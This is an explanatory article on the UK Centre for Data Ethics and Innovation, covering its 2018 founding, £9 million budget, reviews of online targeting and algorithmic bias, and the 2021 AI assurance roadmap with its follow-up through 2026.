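# The UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation: its founding and funding in 2018, and what became of it

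## Why did the UK government create the Centre, and what was it asked to do?

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) advised the UK government on how to govern the use of data and artificial intelligence (AI). It was part of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which was then responsible for data and digital policy. Ministers announced the Centre in November 2017, appointed its board a year later and renamed it in February 2024. Its task was to find where law and regulation had not kept up with the technology and to recommend what to do about it, but it could not make or enforce rules.

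### From a "steward" for data to a government adviser

In 2016, before the government announced the Centre, the Royal Statistical Society and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee both called for a new body on data governance or ethics. DCMS credited them in the UK Government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018). The most developed proposal came in June 2017 from the country's two national academies, the Royal Society for the sciences and the British Academy for the humanities and social sciences. They argued, in the words of the Royal Society's *New governance needed for data use in 21st century* (2017), that the existing framework "cannot keep pace with technological advances". In the British Academy's *Data management and use*, they recommended a set of high-level principles for every use of data and a new body to "steward" the governance of data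 as a whole.

A steward in this sense checks that somebody is doing each job that governance needs, such as foreseeing problems, setting standards or remedying harm, and recommends a fix where nobody is. It does not regulate. The British Academy and Royal Society wanted the steward to be independent of government, industry, universities and civil society, and to last long enough to earn trust. They repeated both conditions when DCMS consulted on the Centre in 2018.

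The Conservative Party's 2017 manifesto included a commitment on data ethics, and on 22 November that year the Chancellor turned it into a plan. In the UK Government's *Autumn Budget 2017* (2017), the Treasury promised a "world-first advisory body" that would work with regulators and industry to "lay the foundations for AI adoption". The promise appears in the chapter on productivity, next to an estimate that AI could add 10% to GDP and be worth up to £2,300 a year to households by 2030. The Treasury started from economic growth, whereas the academies, which also wanted economic benefits, had started from public confidence in how organisations handle data. The academies' report was probably part of the reason for the decision. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that had backed the proposal, credited the report with leading "in part" to the announcement in its *Response to the 2017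 budget announcement* (2017).

In April 2018 the UK Government published its AI Sector Deal, a package of support for the AI industry that listed the Centre as one of three new institutions. On 13 June the DCMS secretary, Matt Hancock, named Roger Taylor as chair and opened a twelve-week consultation on what the Centre should do. Hancock's successor, Jeremy Wright, published the government's response and the names of the board on 20 November.

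The Centre was launched in November 2018, though some secondary accounts wrongly date it to 2019. Research Professional News gives 20 November as the launch date, and the board members' terms began on 26 November, according to the UK Government's *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics*. The error may have arisen because the Centre's first strategy document was not due until spring 2019.

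### The gap that ministers wanted to fill

The UK already had some rules on data use. Parliament had just passed the Data Protection Act 2018, and financial regulators, for example, had safeguards for algorithmic trading. But in its consultation paper, DCMS worried about uses of data that fell between existing rules, or that nobody had thought about when writing them. An employer's software might reject a job application without a clear explanation, and automated tools might reproduce old inequities in the criminal justice system. A handful of companies also held so much data that new entrants might struggle to compete with them.

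The UK Government held that the use of a technology often needs governing, rather than the technology itself. Regulators already covered most of the sectors where these uses appear, so it reasoned that any new powers should probably go to them. But the country had no permanent capacity to look across all those sectors, notice the gaps and say who should close them.

Lord Ashton of Hyde, the DCMS minister in the House of Lords, also cited timing as a reason to start with an adviser and leave legislation until later. He compared the Centre with the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility treatment and embryo research. According to Hansard's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), he told peers that much of the ethical thinking in that field had come before the science. AI was already in use, he argued, so the government could not "sit back" and theorise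 before legislating.

### Three functions

The government fixed the Centre's job in terms of reference, which it attached to the UK Government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), its response to the consultation. They gave the Centre three functions:

- **Analyse and anticipate** risks and opportunities, for instance by reviewing the existing regulatory framework to find gaps and barriers to ethical innovation.
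- **Agree and articulate best practice**, for instance by bringing industry bodies, public services and consumers together on standards and codes of conduct.
- **Advise on the need for action**, for instance by publishing recommendations to government on policy and legislation.

The UK Government described its changes to the original proposals as limited, and they mostly were, but the final text omitted two lines from the June draft. The draft had listed "setting high-level ethical principles" for the deployment of data and AI as a possible activity. Under the draft, the Centre was also expected to report regularly to Parliament on whether the regulation of data and AI was adequate. The final text replaced these reports with an annual report on the Centre's own work. It included no substitute for the line on principles, although a set of principles had been half of what the academies asked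 for in 2017.

The remit was still very wide. DCMS had suggested six themes: targeting, fairness, transparency, liability, access to data, and intellectual property and ownership. Respondents liked them but pointed out that this was a lot for a new body with a modest budget, which Lord Ashton put at £9 million over three years. The government answered with three tests for choosing projects: how much value the work would create, why the Centre should do it rather than somebody else, and how urgent it was. It also turned down a suggestion that the Centre run large education and data literacy campaigns, saying other organisations were better placed to run them. The government set two projects itself in the Autumn Budget of 2018: a study of how companies use data to shape what people see online, and a study of bias in decisions made with algorithms.

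### Not a regulator, and not the only new body

On the day of the launch, Margot James, the digital minister, told MPs that the Centre was "not a new regulator" (UK Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2018). The regulator with the most at stake was the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. In *The Information Commissioner’s response* (2018), the Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, welcomed the decision to leave regulation alone, but reminded DCMS that her office already had a legal duty to advise government on personal data. She also warned that if the Centre ever gained a power to demand information, it might clash with hers and hinder investigations. As far as Lord Ashton knew, the Centre had no such power at the start.

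Of the three institutions in the Sector Deal, only the Centre had a brief on ethics and regulation. The other two were meant to make the AI industry grow. The Office for AI, a unit of civil servants that DCMS shared with the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, was responsible for carrying out the Sector Deal. The AI Council was a committee of outside experts from business and academia, chaired by the entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub, and the Office for AI was its secretariat.

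Outsiders could also confuse the Centre with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which appeared at almost the same time and works on similar questions. The Nuffield Foundation set up the institute as an independent research body outside government, with £5 million over five years and a mission to make data and AI work for people and society. In its submission to DCMS, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2018) proposed that government and regulators handle problems that were already visible, while the institute did slower research and public deliberation on longer-term ones.

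### How the Centre was set up

The Centre was legally an advisory committee of DCMS. Civil servants from the department staffed it, in London, and its chair answered to the DCMS secretary for its performance. The government called this arrangement interim, a way to test the Centre's functions before asking Parliament to put it on a statutory footing, meaning that an Act would establish it and set out its powers. In its published response, the government described this as the Centre's "initial, pre-statutory form". *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched after Government publishes response* (2018), published the next day by the SCL, an association for technology lawyers, wrongly described the new body as already "on a statutory footing".

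Taylor had co-founded Dr Foster, a company that analyses healthcare data, and had led advisory bodies. DCMS chose the eleven members of his board by open competition for two-year terms. Lord Ashton expected the work to take them two to three days a month.

| Member | Background at appointment |
|---|---|
| Steven Croft | Bishop of Oxford; member of the Lords committee on AI |
| Edwina Dunn | Chief executive of the data company Starcount |
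| Luciano Floridi | Professor of philosophy and ethics of information, Oxford |
| Patricia Hodgson | Former chair of Ofcom, the communications regulator |
| Susan Liautaud | Stanford public policy school; founder of the Ethics Incubator |
| Kate Rock | Member of the Lords committee on AI; former company director |
| Richard Sargeant | Chief commercial officer of ASI Data Science |
| Kriti Sharma | Vice president for AI at the software company Sage |
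| Glenys Stacey | Chief Inspector of Probation (joined in February 2019) |
| Adrian Weller | Machine learning researcher, Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute |
| Robert Winston | Professor of science and society, Imperial College London |

The Centre's chair had to agree its annual work programme with the Secretary of State, which gave the minister a say over which questions the Centre studied. Once they had agreed the programme, Lord Ashton said, the Centre's conclusions were not up to the minister.

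The government tightened its own obligations after the consultation, though as policy commitments rather than in legislation. DCMS had first offered to respond to recommendations once a year. Respondents found that too slow for a fast-moving field, so the final version promised an answer to every substantive recommendation within six months, and Lord Ashton confirmed that the deadline would apply to all departments. The Centre would also send an annual report to the Secretary of State, who would lay it before Parliament.

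### Ethics against innovation

DCMS received just over 100 responses, from companies such as Google, IBM and Barclays as well as charities, universities, regulators and professional bodies. Most supported the Centre. Respondents disagreed most sharply over the two halves of its name, "Data Ethics" and "Innovation".

Some businesses thought that the proposals focused too much on ethics and too little on innovation, and that they neglected the differing needs of large and small firms. Industry respondents also preferred voluntary codes to new regulation. The government replied that ethics and innovation support each other, because clear ethical guidelines help companies understand what they may do and give customers a reason to trust the product, and both help responsible products to spread. This is plausible where distrust or legal uncertainty holds a product back, but less convincing where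 a profitable use of data is itself objectionable. DCMS had partly conceded this in June, when it wrote that the Centre might sometimes have to "clarify any trade-offs".

Charities, campaign groups and academics worried about those cases and doubted that the Centre could challenge unethical practice while keeping close links to industry. The government accepted that the Centre should be "mindful of potential conflicts of interest", especially over data sharing, and that the benefits and risks of data fall on different people. It wanted the Centre to bring the different sides together and look for the answer that most benefited society as a whole, but its response included no rule for what should happen if they could not agree. Under its terms of reference, the Centre was to seek an appropriate balance between ethical and innovative uses and also consider the UK's attractiveness to investors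 in data-driven technology, so on paper businesses had less to fear than charities did.

The House of Lords took up the same argument the day after the launch. Lord Maxton suggested that the name was the wrong way round, since innovation would drive the ethics. Lord Ashton called this "a good tension for the centre to consider". Baroness O'Neill, a philosopher, said she had noticed how readily innovation drives ethics in such discussions, and asked for proper rigour in the ethical analysis.

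A smaller group of respondents saw no need for the Centre. Some thought existing law was enough, and the government repeated that the law was a sound foundation but that someone had to keep looking for gaps in it. Others complained that the field was already crowded with institutions. The government replied that the Centre would connect existing institutions rather than duplicate them, and it told the Centre to publish a plan for working with each, including any formal agreements. When the Conservative MP Philip Hollobone asked which public body the government would abolish to make room, James named none and spoke of "a new and growing need".

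Labour MPs, by contrast, worried that an advisory body would not be enough. Liam Byrne counted twelve other regulators and advisory bodies with some oversight of the internet, and said that a centre which only wrote voluntary codes would not stop data breaches or unfair algorithms. Chi Onwurah said that a case such as a recruitment service favouring men for better-paid vacancies needed regulation and enforcement, not an ethical investigation. James replied that some of Onwurah's examples might well be the subject of future legislation, which the government was preparing separately from the Centre.

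## How much money did the Centre have, and what did it pay for?

The Centre had a budget of £9 million, which the UK government published on 26 April 2018 in its announcement of the AI Sector Deal, *Tech sector backs British AI industry with multi million pound investment* (2018). In February 2019 Roger Taylor, the Centre's chair, gave evidence to MPs, recorded in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2019). One of the MPs, Bill Grant, described the money as spread "incrementally" over the three years to 2020–21. That averages £3 million a year, but Taylor said he had £2.5 million for the next twelve months.

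The Centre's £9 million was just under 1% of the Sector Deal, which the UK government valued at up to £0.95 billion. The deal also included £21 million for Tech Nation, a network to help technology companies grow, and a new £10 million supercomputer at Cambridge. The Centre had more money than the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose funding from the Nuffield Foundation works out at £1 million a year.

### A line in the DCMS budget

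The £9 million was departmental spending, not an endowment or a grant to an outside body. DCMS funded the Centre, which was "not a separate legal entity", according to its *Centre for Data Ethics (CDEI) 2 Year Strategy* (2019). The Centre also could not build up reserves. Its minutes record that staff told the board in March 2019 that any underspend from 2018/19 would not roll over into the next year. The Centre had only three staff in 2018, so it probably spent little in its first financial year and may never have used the full £9 million.

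Its annual budget then grew by 80%, from £2.5 million in 2019/20 to £4.5 million in 2021/22, according to the two-year review that the UK Government published in July 2021. The review has no figure for 2018/19 or 2020/21. If DCMS kept to the original plan, the Centre's budget for those two years totalled £6.5 million, most of it presumably meant for 2020/21. By May 2020 the Centre was preparing for the autumn Spending Review, in which the Treasury settles what departments may spend. Minutes of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2020) show board members discussing how to tie the Centre's case to national priorities such as leaving the EU and economic recovery from the pandemic.

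Most of the money probably went on staff. The Centre had 46 staff in 2021, so £4.5 million comes to about £98,000 each, which had to cover salaries, overheads and any outside research. In February that year, DCMS advertised for an executive director to lead up to 50 people, on a salary of £93,000 to £115,000 (Civil Service World, *DCMS upgrades Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation role*, 2021). DCMS had moved the job up a grade to reflect the Centre's expanding role.

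The staff did not keep growing after 2021. The Centre, by then renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA), had about 32.9 full-time equivalent (FTE) staff at the end of 2023–24, with part-time posts counted as fractions of full-time ones. That figure comes from *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (Murray, 2025), an answer by Ian Murray, a minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which took over the Centre in 2023. He at first declined to give a figure for the year before, saying the Centre had then belonged to DCMS, but eight days later he answered a follow-up question with a figure of 29.9. That looks like a fall of a third from the 46 staff in 2021, although the 46 may be a count of individuals, in which case the real drop was smaller.

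DCMS also hired Boston Consulting Group for eight weeks in early 2021 to advise on how to shape the Centre for its future functions, according to a contract notice from DCMS (2021). The fee was £350,000, equal to 14% of the Centre's budget for 2019/20, though it may not have come out of the Centre's own funds.

### What the budget ruled out

Taylor told the committee what the Centre could not afford to do. He thought it "over-optimistic" to expect a budget of that size to make much difference to public awareness of AI, so the Centre would concentrate on listening to the public instead. It could not find out exactly where organisations were using algorithms across the whole economy. He also said that, certainly in the first year, the Centre would not send a "hit team" to regulators that phoned with an AI problem, though some people imagined it would. The committee's chair, Norman Lamb, asked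 whether the Centre would look at what the NHS should get back when companies profit from patient data. Taylor was keen to pursue the question but had not found a budget for it.

He told Grant that the Centre would need funding "on a larger scale" to cover all the issues the public could reasonably expect it to cover, even without new powers or a bigger role in public education, but he would not name a sum. When another MP, Vicky Ford, asked whether a lack of money was holding the Centre back, he said it had to move at the speed of its partners, because it could not audit algorithms on behalf of banks and police forces.

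The board was also unsure whether money was the main constraint. At the March meeting, members saw "little room for slack" in the 2019/20 budget and agreed that significant extra work would require either more money or postponing something else. But one suggestion in the same discussion was that technical skills were a bigger risk than money. In April, according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2019), members called resourcing a consistent risk and then discussed what to do if the Centre underspent. In its first full year, the Centre seems to have been short of specialists and willing partners at least as much as of money.

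Taylor also worried about conditions on the Centre's funding. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, noticed that the 2018 Budget announced money for named projects, and asked whether the Centre could pay for work that cut across government policy. Taylor replied that the £2.5 million was not conditional on specific projects, though the Centre had agreed to carry out particular pieces of work. In future he wanted a core sum that the board could spend as it chose, because tying funds too tightly to projects would limit its independence. Ministers would have to pay for anything they wanted that the core budget could not cover. Ford also raised the idea of funding ethical work from the planned tax on digital companies. Taylor had no settled view, but he saw a problem if a regulator's income depended on the success of the industry it regulated.

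The work programme of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2019) allocated about half of the Centre's resources to the two projects that the government had chosen, with about 25% each for reviews of online targeting and algorithmic bias. Another 15% went to identifying the main risks and opportunities in data-driven technology, 10% to short projects on live issues and 5% to preparing a "state of the nation" report. The programme gives no percentage for administration, which presumably took the remaining 20%. If the split applied to cash as well as staff time, each of the two reviews had roughly £625,000 in 2019/20.

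### The review of online targeting

The targeting review examined how companies use data to shape what people see online. It concentrated on personalised advertising and on recommendation systems, which choose the posts or videos a platform shows each user. These systems record what people do online and predict how they will react to each item. They then show whatever best serves the goal they were designed for, often the item a user is most likely to click on, and use the reaction to improve the next prediction.

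The polling company Ipsos MORI studied public opinion for the Centre and Sciencewise, a public dialogue programme, and published the results as *Public Attitudes Towards Online Targeting* (2020). The Centre also commissioned a survey of the field led by David Beer of York University, issued an open call for evidence, examined the powers of eight regulators and interviewed online platforms.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published its conclusions in *Online targeting* on 4 February 2020, two months behind schedule. People liked the convenience of targeting but became concerned when they learned how widespread and sophisticated it was, and they worried most about its effect on vulnerable people. They wanted more control over targeting, rather than an end to it, and somebody to hold the companies to account. The Centre concluded that existing law and self-regulation could not meet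 that expectation.

The Centre was more cautious about whether targeting does harm. Critics blamed targeting for exploiting vulnerable people, undermining democracy and increasing discrimination, but the Centre described the evidence for these claims as contested, and the platforms held much of the data that could settle the matter. It therefore proposed no specific restrictions on targeting. Its main recommendation was that the government's planned online harms regulator should oversee targeting through a code of practice, with powers to demand information and to give independent experts access to platforms' data. It also wanted platforms to keep public archives of political adverts and of adverts for jobs, credit, housing and age-restricted products. Seeking access to data before proposing restrictions was reasonable given how little outsiders could see, but it left others to establish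 whether targeting does harm.

### The review of bias in algorithmic decisions

An algorithm can treat some groups of people unfairly, for instance when its designers train it on records of unfair past decisions. The Centre looked for this in policing, local government, financial services and recruitment, where decisions greatly affect people's lives and where a well-designed algorithm might also expose or reduce existing bias. It planned to review the literature, do technical research and hold public workshops. According to the UK government, it worked with the Cabinet Office's Race Disparity Unit on crime and justice.

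The final report was due in March 2020 but came out in November. The pandemic may have caused some of the delay, since the Centre had lent staff to NHSX, the health service's digital unit.

The Centre's main concern was accountability. Using an algorithm to make a decision can make it harder to see who is responsible for the outcome, and the Centre insisted that an organisation's leaders remain responsible whether a person or a machine makes the decision day to day. Members of the public who took part in the research also cared most about accountability and wanted a human in the loop. The Centre also argued that good data can help, because an employer that knows how its treatment of different groups varies can look for the cause and correct it. It preferred strengthening each sector's regulators over creating a single AI regulator, and it saw a need for industry standards and professional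 services to check algorithms, an idea it developed in its 2021 roadmap on AI assurance.

Its firmest recommendation was a mandatory duty of transparency for every public body whose algorithms have a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals. The Centre also asked the government to issue guidance on what the Equality Act requires of organisations that use algorithms.

### How the government replied

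The government had six months to reply to each review, which gave it until August 2020 for targeting and May 2021 for bias. It seems to have missed both deadlines. Oliver Dowden (2021), by then DCMS secretary, sent Taylor what he called an "update" on each review on 1 July 2021, almost seventeen months after the targeting report and about seven months after the bias report.

| What the Centre recommended | What Dowden reported in July 2021 |
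|---|---|
| A regulator to oversee online targeting systems | The draft Online Safety Bill covered recommendation systems on services with user-generated content, with Ofcom as regulator and fines of up to £18 million or 10% of global turnover |
| Regulation of targeted advertising as well as other content | The online safety rules would not cover advertising |
| A power to make platforms open their data to researchers | A commitment to investigate the option |
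| Formal coordination between regulators | The ICO, Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority had formed a joint forum |
| A mandatory transparency duty for public bodies | Plans to pilot transparency measures |
| A possible larger role for the Equality and Human Rights Commission on algorithmic discrimination | The commission was considering AI as a priority and writing guidance for public bodies |

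The delay was partly a formality. The government had been publishing policy on online safety throughout 2020, and Dowden could point to its full response on online harms that December, ten months after the targeting review. The Centre judged that the draft bill had adopted the "spirit" of its recommendations. It is hard to tell how much of the bill was due to the Centre, because DCMS officials were already developing the policy during the review and the Centre shared its evidence with them as it worked.

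Dowden's reply on bias was less substantial, though it included two concrete measures. The Department for Education had commissioned the Centre to write guidance for councils on using data analytics in children's social care, and a purchasing scheme for public bodies buying AI now included ethical requirements for suppliers. But he also cited a forthcoming innovation strategy and a campaign for women in innovation, which are only loosely related to biased algorithms. He neither accepted nor rejected the mandatory transparency duty.

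### The transparency standard

The government produced a standard instead of a duty. Now called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, it is a common format in which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use and what they use them for. The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), a Cabinet Office unit set up in January 2021, published it on 29 November that year. In Hansard's *Standard for Algorithmic Transparency* (2021), ministers described the UK as one of the first countries to make progress on such a national standard.

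The CDDO owned the standard, but the Centre had a large part in it. After the bias review, the Centre worked with the CDDO and the research company BritainThinks to ask members of the public what meaningful transparency would look like, then helped develop and test the standard. A standard sets out how a public body should describe an algorithm but, unlike the Centre's original recommendation, does not by itself oblige the body to describe anything, so the organisations with the most to hide can stay out. Public bodies first took up the standard through pilots, and the CDDO and the Centre announced the first reports from these on the Centre's blog, which was later renamed after the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

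## What did the 2021 AI assurance roadmap propose, and what was built on it?

A public body that follows the transparency standard describes its own algorithm, and readers have to trust the description. The Centre took up that problem in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, published on 8 December 2021. The roadmap proposed a new industry of assessors who would do for AI roughly what auditors do for company accounts. The Centre defined AI assurance as measuring and evaluating whether an AI system is trustworthy, and communicating the result to people who rely on the system.

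The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics in public office, had argued in 2020 that AI regulation needed an assurance body, though it meant one that would look for gaps between regulators rather than test products. The Centre's own bias review had taken a similar view, and the National AI Strategy of September 2021 committed the government to publishing a roadmap. In his foreword to the roadmap, the technology minister, Chris Philp, described assurance as "a market-based complement to more formal regulation". Since then, the government has encouraged companies to buy checks on their AI but has not generally required them to.

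### Trust, and whether a system deserves it

The Centre distinguished between whether people trust an AI system and whether it deserves that trust. Buyers may harm people by trusting a bad system, or miss the benefits of a good one by distrusting it. Both errors were likely in 2021, because few buyers could check a supplier's claims. In the Centre's survey that year, over a fifth of organisations that planned to introduce AI but had not yet done so said that uncertainty about regulation and legal responsibility was a barrier.

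Somebody therefore has to gather reliable evidence about the system, and then put it in a form that a buyer, a regulator or a member of the public can use. In a longer version of the roadmap, issued the same day, the CDEI borrowed the structure for this from accountancy, where an assurance engagement has five elements. Take an employer that wants to buy software to rank job applicants by their CVs:

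1. **Three parties.** The vendor is responsible for the software, an independent assessor examines it, and the employer relies on the result.
2. **A subject that someone can measure.** "Is it fair?" is too vague. "Does it shortlist men and women at different rates?" will do.
3. **Criteria.** The parties agree how to calculate the difference and what they will compare it with.
4. **Evidence.** The assessor runs the software on enough CVs, from people like the employer's real applicants.
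5. **A conclusion.** The assessor reports what the evidence supports, in terms the employer can act on.

Suppose the assessor finds that the software shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women. Another assessor with the same CVs and the same formula should get the same figures, but whether the gap is acceptable depends on the job, the reasons for the gap and the Equality Act. A test also cannot reveal that the vendor gave the software the wrong goal. If the goal was to find people who resemble past recruits, the software might pass every accuracy test and still repeat the employer's old prejudices. The employer also has to pass some of the evidence on to its recruiters, who need to know how far to rely on the ranking, and to applicants, who need to know enough to exercise their rights.

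Some of this work is compliance assurance, in which the assessor checks whether a system meets a fixed rule or standard. The answer is yes or no, so ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria, insists that each criterion be binary. Risk assurance starts from an open question, such as how the CV software might affect applicants who took years out to raise children, and relies much more on judgement. It usually takes the form of an impact assessment. Canada's government, for example, makes its departments answer 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation for their automated decision systems.

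The CDEI warned against confusing the two. Certifying a system where no standard exists may give the buyer false confidence, and running a long, open-ended inquiry where a good standard exists wastes the client's money.

### Six priorities

The Centre thought that the UK's law firms, accountants and technology companies could form the basis of an assurance industry, but that their efforts were fragmented. It set six priorities.

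| Priority | Problem in 2021 | Who was to do what |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Organisations sought assurance mainly on risks to their reputation | Developers and buyers of AI were to work out which risks they answered for, and demand evidence about them |
| Market | Young and fragmented, serving mostly developers | Government, regulators and companies were to fill skills gaps and strengthen incentives to provide good assurance |
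| Standards | Many projects, few of them useful to an assessor | Standards bodies were to agree how to measure risks such as bias, and how organisations should manage AI |
| Profession | No clear way to tell a good assessor from a bad one | Professional and accreditation bodies were to test ways of qualifying people and "checking the checkers" |
| Regulation | A few regulators had made a start | Regulators were to turn their concerns about AI into requirements that an assessor could check |
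| Independent research | Weak links between researchers and industry | Companies were to give researchers access to systems and ways to report flaws |

The Centre gave itself a supporting role in all six. It would publish a guide to assurance techniques, build assurance into its projects with police forces, councils and defence organisations, and advise on the government's planned white paper on AI. It would also convene a forum on accreditation with members including the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks the competence of certifiers; BCS, the professional body for IT; and the accountants' institute ICAEW. The Centre could not compel any of them to act, and the roadmap included no budget.

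### Guidance and a market study, 2022 to 2024

Work on standards came first. In October 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the National Physical Laboratory opened the AI Standards Hub, which the government had conceived and funded, to help British organisations take part in writing international standards. This carried out the 2021 priority more or less as planned.

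Most of the work that followed the roadmap was meant to raise demand for AI assurance. In late 2022 the Centre reported that companies knew too little about the available techniques and standards. It responded in June 2023 with a portfolio of real examples of assurance techniques, assembled with the trade association techUK. DSIT, which had taken over the Centre by then, published an introduction to AI assurance in February 2024 and a guide for employers buying AI for recruitment the following month.

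DSIT's market study *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, published in November 2024, drew on a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, interviews with 30 more and focus groups with 35 members of the public. Of the business leaders surveyed, 98% had heard of risk assessments, but 62% knew of bias audits and 35% of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their own AI complied with existing UK rules. Demand for assurance, which the Centre had put first on its list, was still weak after three years of guidance.

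DSIT responded mostly with more guidance. It promised an online platform for assurance resources and a free self-assessment tool, AI Management Essentials, which it hoped to make part of government purchasing. It also planned to develop a glossary with the US standards agency NIST to reconcile British and American terms. The purchasing proposal went furthest beyond the 2021 plan, because a supplier that wants a government contract has a reason to comply even where no law applies.

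### What is the market worth?

The consultancy Frontier Economics, which did the economic analysis for the study, estimated that AI assurance contributed £1.01 billion to the UK economy in 2024. This figure is gross value added, the value of what an industry produces minus the value of the goods and services it uses up. DSIT counted 524 firms with about 12,600 employees, and said the UK market was larger, relative to the economy, than those of the US, Germany and France.

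Much less than £1 billion of this is independent checking. The largest group of suppliers, 225 of the 524, were AI developers. Only 84 firms specialised in assurance, and they accounted for £0.36 billion.

Ministers have used two projections for the size of the UK's AI assurance market in 2035. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* projects £6.53 billion if the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, which works out at roughly 18% to 19% a year, even if many of the present barriers remain. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives a higher figure of £18.8 billion, on the condition that the country overcomes the barriers to widespread adoption of AI. That would take growth of about 30% a year, and the roadmap does not show how the figure was calculated.

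The condition matters more than the figure, because assurance grows with the use of AI, and how fast companies adopt AI depends mostly on things outside assurance policy. The reasoning is also partly circular, since the government wants more assurance in order to speed up adoption. The minister, Feryal Clark (2025), told Parliament the market "could be worth as much as" £18.8 billion, which makes the figure a maximum, but her foreword to the roadmap says "over", which makes it a minimum. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* applied the figure to the whole AI market rather than to AI assurance alone.

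### The 2025 roadmap

DSIT had promised this second roadmap by the end of 2024 but published it on 3 September 2025. It is narrower than the Centre's roadmap and concerns third-party assurance, meaning assurance by an organisation independent of the one that builds or uses the system. Its four themes are quality, skills, innovation and access to information.

DSIT considered three options for ensuring quality: certifying individual assessors, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with individuals, and with AI auditors in particular, because auditing is the most mature part of the field. Certifying processes can be slow and expensive. Approval under one long-established scheme for cybersecurity products takes six months to a year on average. Certifying processes might also suggest that experts agree on methods when they don't. Accrediting firms would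 achieve little while there were so few standards to accredit them against.

This reversed the order the CDEI had expected in 2021, when it thought the practical first step would be to accredit particular services, such as certification schemes, once the standards for them existed. Four years later the standards were still incomplete, and DSIT went ahead with the part that depended on them least.

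DSIT also announced a new AI Assurance Innovation Fund of £11 million, more than the Centre's original three-year budget. DSIT's previous grant scheme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, had awarded just over £500,000 to four teams working on bias in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education. The new fund is for methods of assessing "high-capability" AI systems in the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy. The Centre had also wanted better techniques, but for all kinds of AI, including fairly ordinary tools such as CV software. DSIT planned to open the first round in spring 2026. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed the fund as active in July 2026 but named no recipients.

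### The consortium of June 2026

DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium on 9 June 2026, nine months after promising it. BCS leads the consortium, and the technologist Emma McGuigan chairs it. The other founding members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and techUK runs an advisory group for industry. The consortium has an initial term of one year to write a voluntary code of ethics, draw up a skills framework and map the information that assessors need from their clients. A certification or registration scheme for assessors would come later.

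All this continues the 2021 priority on building a profession, but too little has changed since. The Centre had listed BCS and UKAS for its accreditation forum, which was supposed to find a workable route to professional status. Four and a half years later, both bodies were in a new group doing preparatory work for a profession. The main advance is that DSIT has chosen a route and given the group specific documents to produce.

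### Did the Centre's five-year vision come true?

The Centre's stated vision was a "thriving and effective" assurance ecosystem within five years, by 8 December 2026. By then, professional services firms, start-ups and public bodies would independently verify whether AI systems did what their makers claimed.

The UK has a market for AI assurance. The government counted 17 specialist firms in its 2023 study of the AI sector and 84 in 2024. If the whole market has kept growing at its earlier rate, it is now worth about £1.4 billion. That is still less than the nearly £4 billion contributed in 2019 by the UK cybersecurity industry, which the Centre took as its model, though the Centre set no date for reaching that size.

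The Centre asked for an international standard on how organisations manage AI, and one now exists, ISO/IEC 42001. By September 2025 UKAS was piloting accreditation for the bodies that certify companies against it. BSI offers a service that tests algorithms and datasets, using an international standard to measure bias.

In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK reported an appetite for assurance in every sector it had examined, including finance, health and defence, but said "the profession to deliver it credibly" did not yet exist. It said the field lacked an agreed framework of skills, clear careers and a professional body to uphold standards. techUK's members sell and buy these services and it is helping to run the consortium, so it has an interest in reporting both the appetite and the gaps, but it had little reason to understate progress. *Growing the UK's AI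 assurance market in defence and security* (2026), written by researchers for techUK, found that supply and demand were both still limited in defence, where the Centre had planned to build assurance into its own projects.

The Centre was right that an AI assurance industry would grow, but too hopeful about how soon buyers could rely on it. An employer choosing CV software in December 2026 can find an assessor far more easily than in 2021, but there is still no recognised British qualification to judge the assessor by.

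### Can assurance work if nobody has to buy it?

The Centre recognised in 2021 that vendors with something to hide have the least reason to pay for an inspection, and it warned of "ethics washing", in which companies commission whatever checks will flatter them. DSIT's market study found that most customers were still buying assurance to protect their reputations. They could have other reasons. The Social Market Foundation argued in *Assuring growth* (2024) that AI developers and companies planning to deploy AI both stand to gain from managing its risks well, because they lose less to service disruptions, insurance costs and lawsuits. In *Going pro* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the US-based Center for Democracy and Technology set out options for an AI assurance profession. They argued, in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI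 assurance*, that certification would need help from policymakers and regulators, perhaps through subsidies.

The government replied in 2024 that companies will need assurance under any regulatory framework, to show that their systems are trustworthy and comply with the rules. It also said it intended to place binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In 2021 the CDEI had pointed out that companies already had to comply with data protection, equality and sector-specific law. It had also defended caution about detailed rules, arguing that a government that acts too soon may set the standard too low.

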